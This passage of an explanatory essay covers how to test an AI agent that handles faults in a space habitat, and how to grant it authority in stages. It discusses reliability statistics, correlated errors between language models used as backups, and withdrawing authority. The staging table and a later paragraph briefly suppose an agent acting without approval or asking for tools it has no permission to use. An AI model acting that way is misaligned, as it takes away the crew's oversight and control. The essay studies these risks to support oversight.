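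No space agency seems to have published error rates from such a trial. The trial would be slow for urgent faults, although controllers could also compare the agent's responses to lesser alarms with their own. The station has 29 Class 2 alarms a year, so collecting 299 would take about ten years, or longer if several had the same cause.

The controllers' decisions are also an imperfect standard for judging the agent. During the false ammonia alarm of 2015, an agent that advised staying behind the hatch would have disagreed with Houston's decision to call off the first evacuation, but might still have been right. Silent running also can't show whether the crew would follow the agent's advice when they should, because they never see it.

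### The faults that nobody put in the test

All these tests except silent running depend on somebody's choice of faults, and even replay includes only faults that have already happened. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) points out that a long run of successes can occur because the test procedure never produces the inputs on which the system fails. Running the same procedure for longer would not reveal those failures.

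Suppose that engineers foresaw 90% of the kinds of anomaly a habitat will have. The agent fails on only 0.1% of those, which 2,995 clean tests would support, but it fails on half of the others. Its real failure rate is then

0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 5.1%,

about fifty times what the tests suggest. Improving the agent on the foreseen faults would hardly change this.

The same thing happens with doubts about a safety analysis. In an example by Strigini (2025), an analysis puts the risk at 1 in 10 million, but there is a 10% chance that the analysis is wrong and the risk is really 1 in 100. The overall risk is then about 1 in 1,000, nearly all of it from the chance that the analysis is wrong.

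Engineers can reduce the number of faults their tests miss, but not to zero. A separate team could invent faults and keep them secret from the designers, or software could combine known faults at random. Engineers could also estimate how much they tend to miss by listing possible faults using only the station's first ten years of records, then counting how many later anomalies were not on the list. If a quarter were missing, they would have some idea of how incomplete their next list might be.

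### Backups that fail together

A backup seems to make testing the agent less important, because the backup can catch the agent's mistakes. If two safeguards fail independently, each 1 time in 100, both will fail together only 1 time in 10,000.

They are seldom fully independent. Jones (2025), in *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, puts the typical share of failures with a common cause at one tenth. If 10% of each safeguard's failures come from a cause that disables both, the chance that both fail is

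0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² ≈ 0.0011,

or about 1 in 1,000. A third safeguard of the same type would barely help, because the shared cause would disable it too.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Both safeguards fail |
|---|---|
| None | 1 time in 10,000 |
| 10% | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 50% | about 1 in 200 |
| 80% | about 1 in 125 |

Two agents built on the same language model probably belong near the bottom of this table. Even different models make many of the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from three companies. The correlation between human forecasters is usually 0.1 to 0.3. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, less often than the best single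 model (90.5%).

Those percentages come from law and forecasting, so they don't carry over to cooling pumps in a habitat. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tended to share more of their errors. If that also holds for diagnosing faults, a crew that picks the two most accurate models may get less of a backup than it expects.

Two agents that share a power supply will both stop if it fails, but the crew will at least notice. If they share a sensor network and a sensor on a pipe sticks at a normal value, both will report that all is well. A mechanical gauge on that pipe would be a better second safeguard than another agent.

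Spare parts protect against only some common-cause failures. Jones's *Common Cause Failures and Ultra Reliability* distinguishes a single outside event from a shared defect. A power surge might destroy both working computers but leave a stored spare intact. If the fault is in the model, the spare will have it too. Based on the space station's record, Jones (2016) thinks common-cause failures are likely in life support on the way to Mars and will probably require design changes rather than spares.

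Proving by testing that safeguards fail independently is also impractical. Showing with 95% confidence that two safeguards fail together less than 1 time in 10,000 would take 29,956 joint trials without a double failure. Butler and Finelli concluded that experiments could not justify the assumption of independence for software that has to be extremely reliable. Separate power, separate sensors and different technology are therefore worth having even when nobody can calculate how much they help.

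### When the system changes after testing

Test results apply only to the system that engineers tested, and that system will change over a three-year mission. Somebody may update the model, pumps will wear, and the crew may connect pipes that the design kept separate.

An update that fixes a known mistake might introduce a new one that has not been found. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) considers how much an old version's record should count toward a new version. The old record counts in full only if the new version is certain to be no worse. That is hard to claim for a language model, because retraining can change its answers to questions unrelated to the fix.

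Old evidence loses much of its value without certainty that the new conditions are no more dangerous. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that has a clean record in winter and then drives in summer. With an assumed 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous, 1,000 clean winter scenarios are worth only about 120 summer ones. The car stays the same in this example, so the figure doesn't apply to a new version of the software.

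The safest rule is not to change the model during the mission unless it has a dangerous fault. If it does, engineers on Earth can repeat all the tests on copies of the ship's computer. With 100 copies, 2,995 ten-minute simulations would take about five hours, plus the time to judge the answers. The new version could then run in the background on the ship while the old one stayed in use, and the crew should keep a copy of the old version in case they need to switch back to it.

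Ageing is harder to handle because nobody schedules it. An agent tested on new pumps may classify a pump as faulty because its current draw rises every month. Engineers can include worn parts and drifting sensors in the simulations, and adjust the simulations as measurements arrive from the ship.

Repairs can suddenly make an agent's information about the habitat wrong. If the crew runs a hose from one cooling loop to another, closing a valve may now stop both. After any such change, the agent should lose permission to operate the affected equipment until somebody has updated the agent's records and rerun the tests that involve that equipment.

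### Granting authority in stages

*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) describes a circular problem for cars that also applies here. Only wide use can show that the system is safe enough, but nobody can justify wide use without that evidence. The usual solution is to give the system little authority at first and extend it as evidence accumulates. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) propose this for new types of system in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, with each extension small enough to keep the risk acceptable.

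The stages for a habitat might look like this. The test counts are illustrative, and a "clean" test is one without a dangerous mistake.

| Stage | What the agent may do | Condition for advancing | Reason to withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | Record its advice | 299 clean fault injections, including faults the designers had not seen | Dangerous advice that nobody can explain |
| Advice | Question the crew and recommend actions | Crews do better with it than with a good chart, and reject planted wrong advice | Crews do worse with it |
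| Consent | Carry out reversible actions that a person approves | 2,995 clean tests for each type of action, and an override that works in time | It acts without approval, or an override fails |
| Acting alone | Carry out a short list of reversible actions that can't wait | No further stage | A backup fails, or the equipment or model changes |

Agents should not reach the last stage for irreversible actions, however good their record. Withdrawal should also take effect at once, without a debate about statistics. That is possible only if the crew can run the habitat without the agent, so planners should check that the crew can do so before every promotion.

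A testing stage without failures is weak evidence that an agent is reliable. An agent that mishandled one urgent anomaly in ten would still have an 84% chance of getting through a year without a failure, and a 60% chance of getting through three. Many unreliable agents would therefore be promoted by chance.

In aviation, dependence can be justified in stages. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) notes that flight tests can't show that a new type of airliner will be safe for its whole working life. They only have to justify flying a few aircraft for the first six months, which then provide evidence for the next six. This works because a fleet makes many flights in six months, whereas a single habitat would have about one urgent anomaly in that time.

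The objection to waiting is valid, and it is a good reason to base promotion on the number of cases handled rather than the number of months. Suppose planners think an agent is equally likely to be good, failing in 0.1% of cases, or bad, failing in 10%. If it handles five anomalies, about as many as a Mars mission would have, without failing, the chance that it is good rises from 50% to only 63%. Thirty drills without a failure raise that chance to 96%, if the drills are realistic.

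Strigini's slides also refer to "surprise-free operation under strict monitoring", a stricter test than operation without accidents. An agent can surprise people without causing harm, for example by asking for a tool it has no permission to use or by giving a correct diagnosis for a wrong reason. Such surprises should be more common than failures, so planners can learn more from them in a short stage.

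A failure is also much stronger evidence than a success. In the same example, a single failure would lower the chance that the agent is good from 50% to 1%. A short trial can therefore give planners a strong reason to reduce the agent's authority, even when it is too short to justify increasing it.
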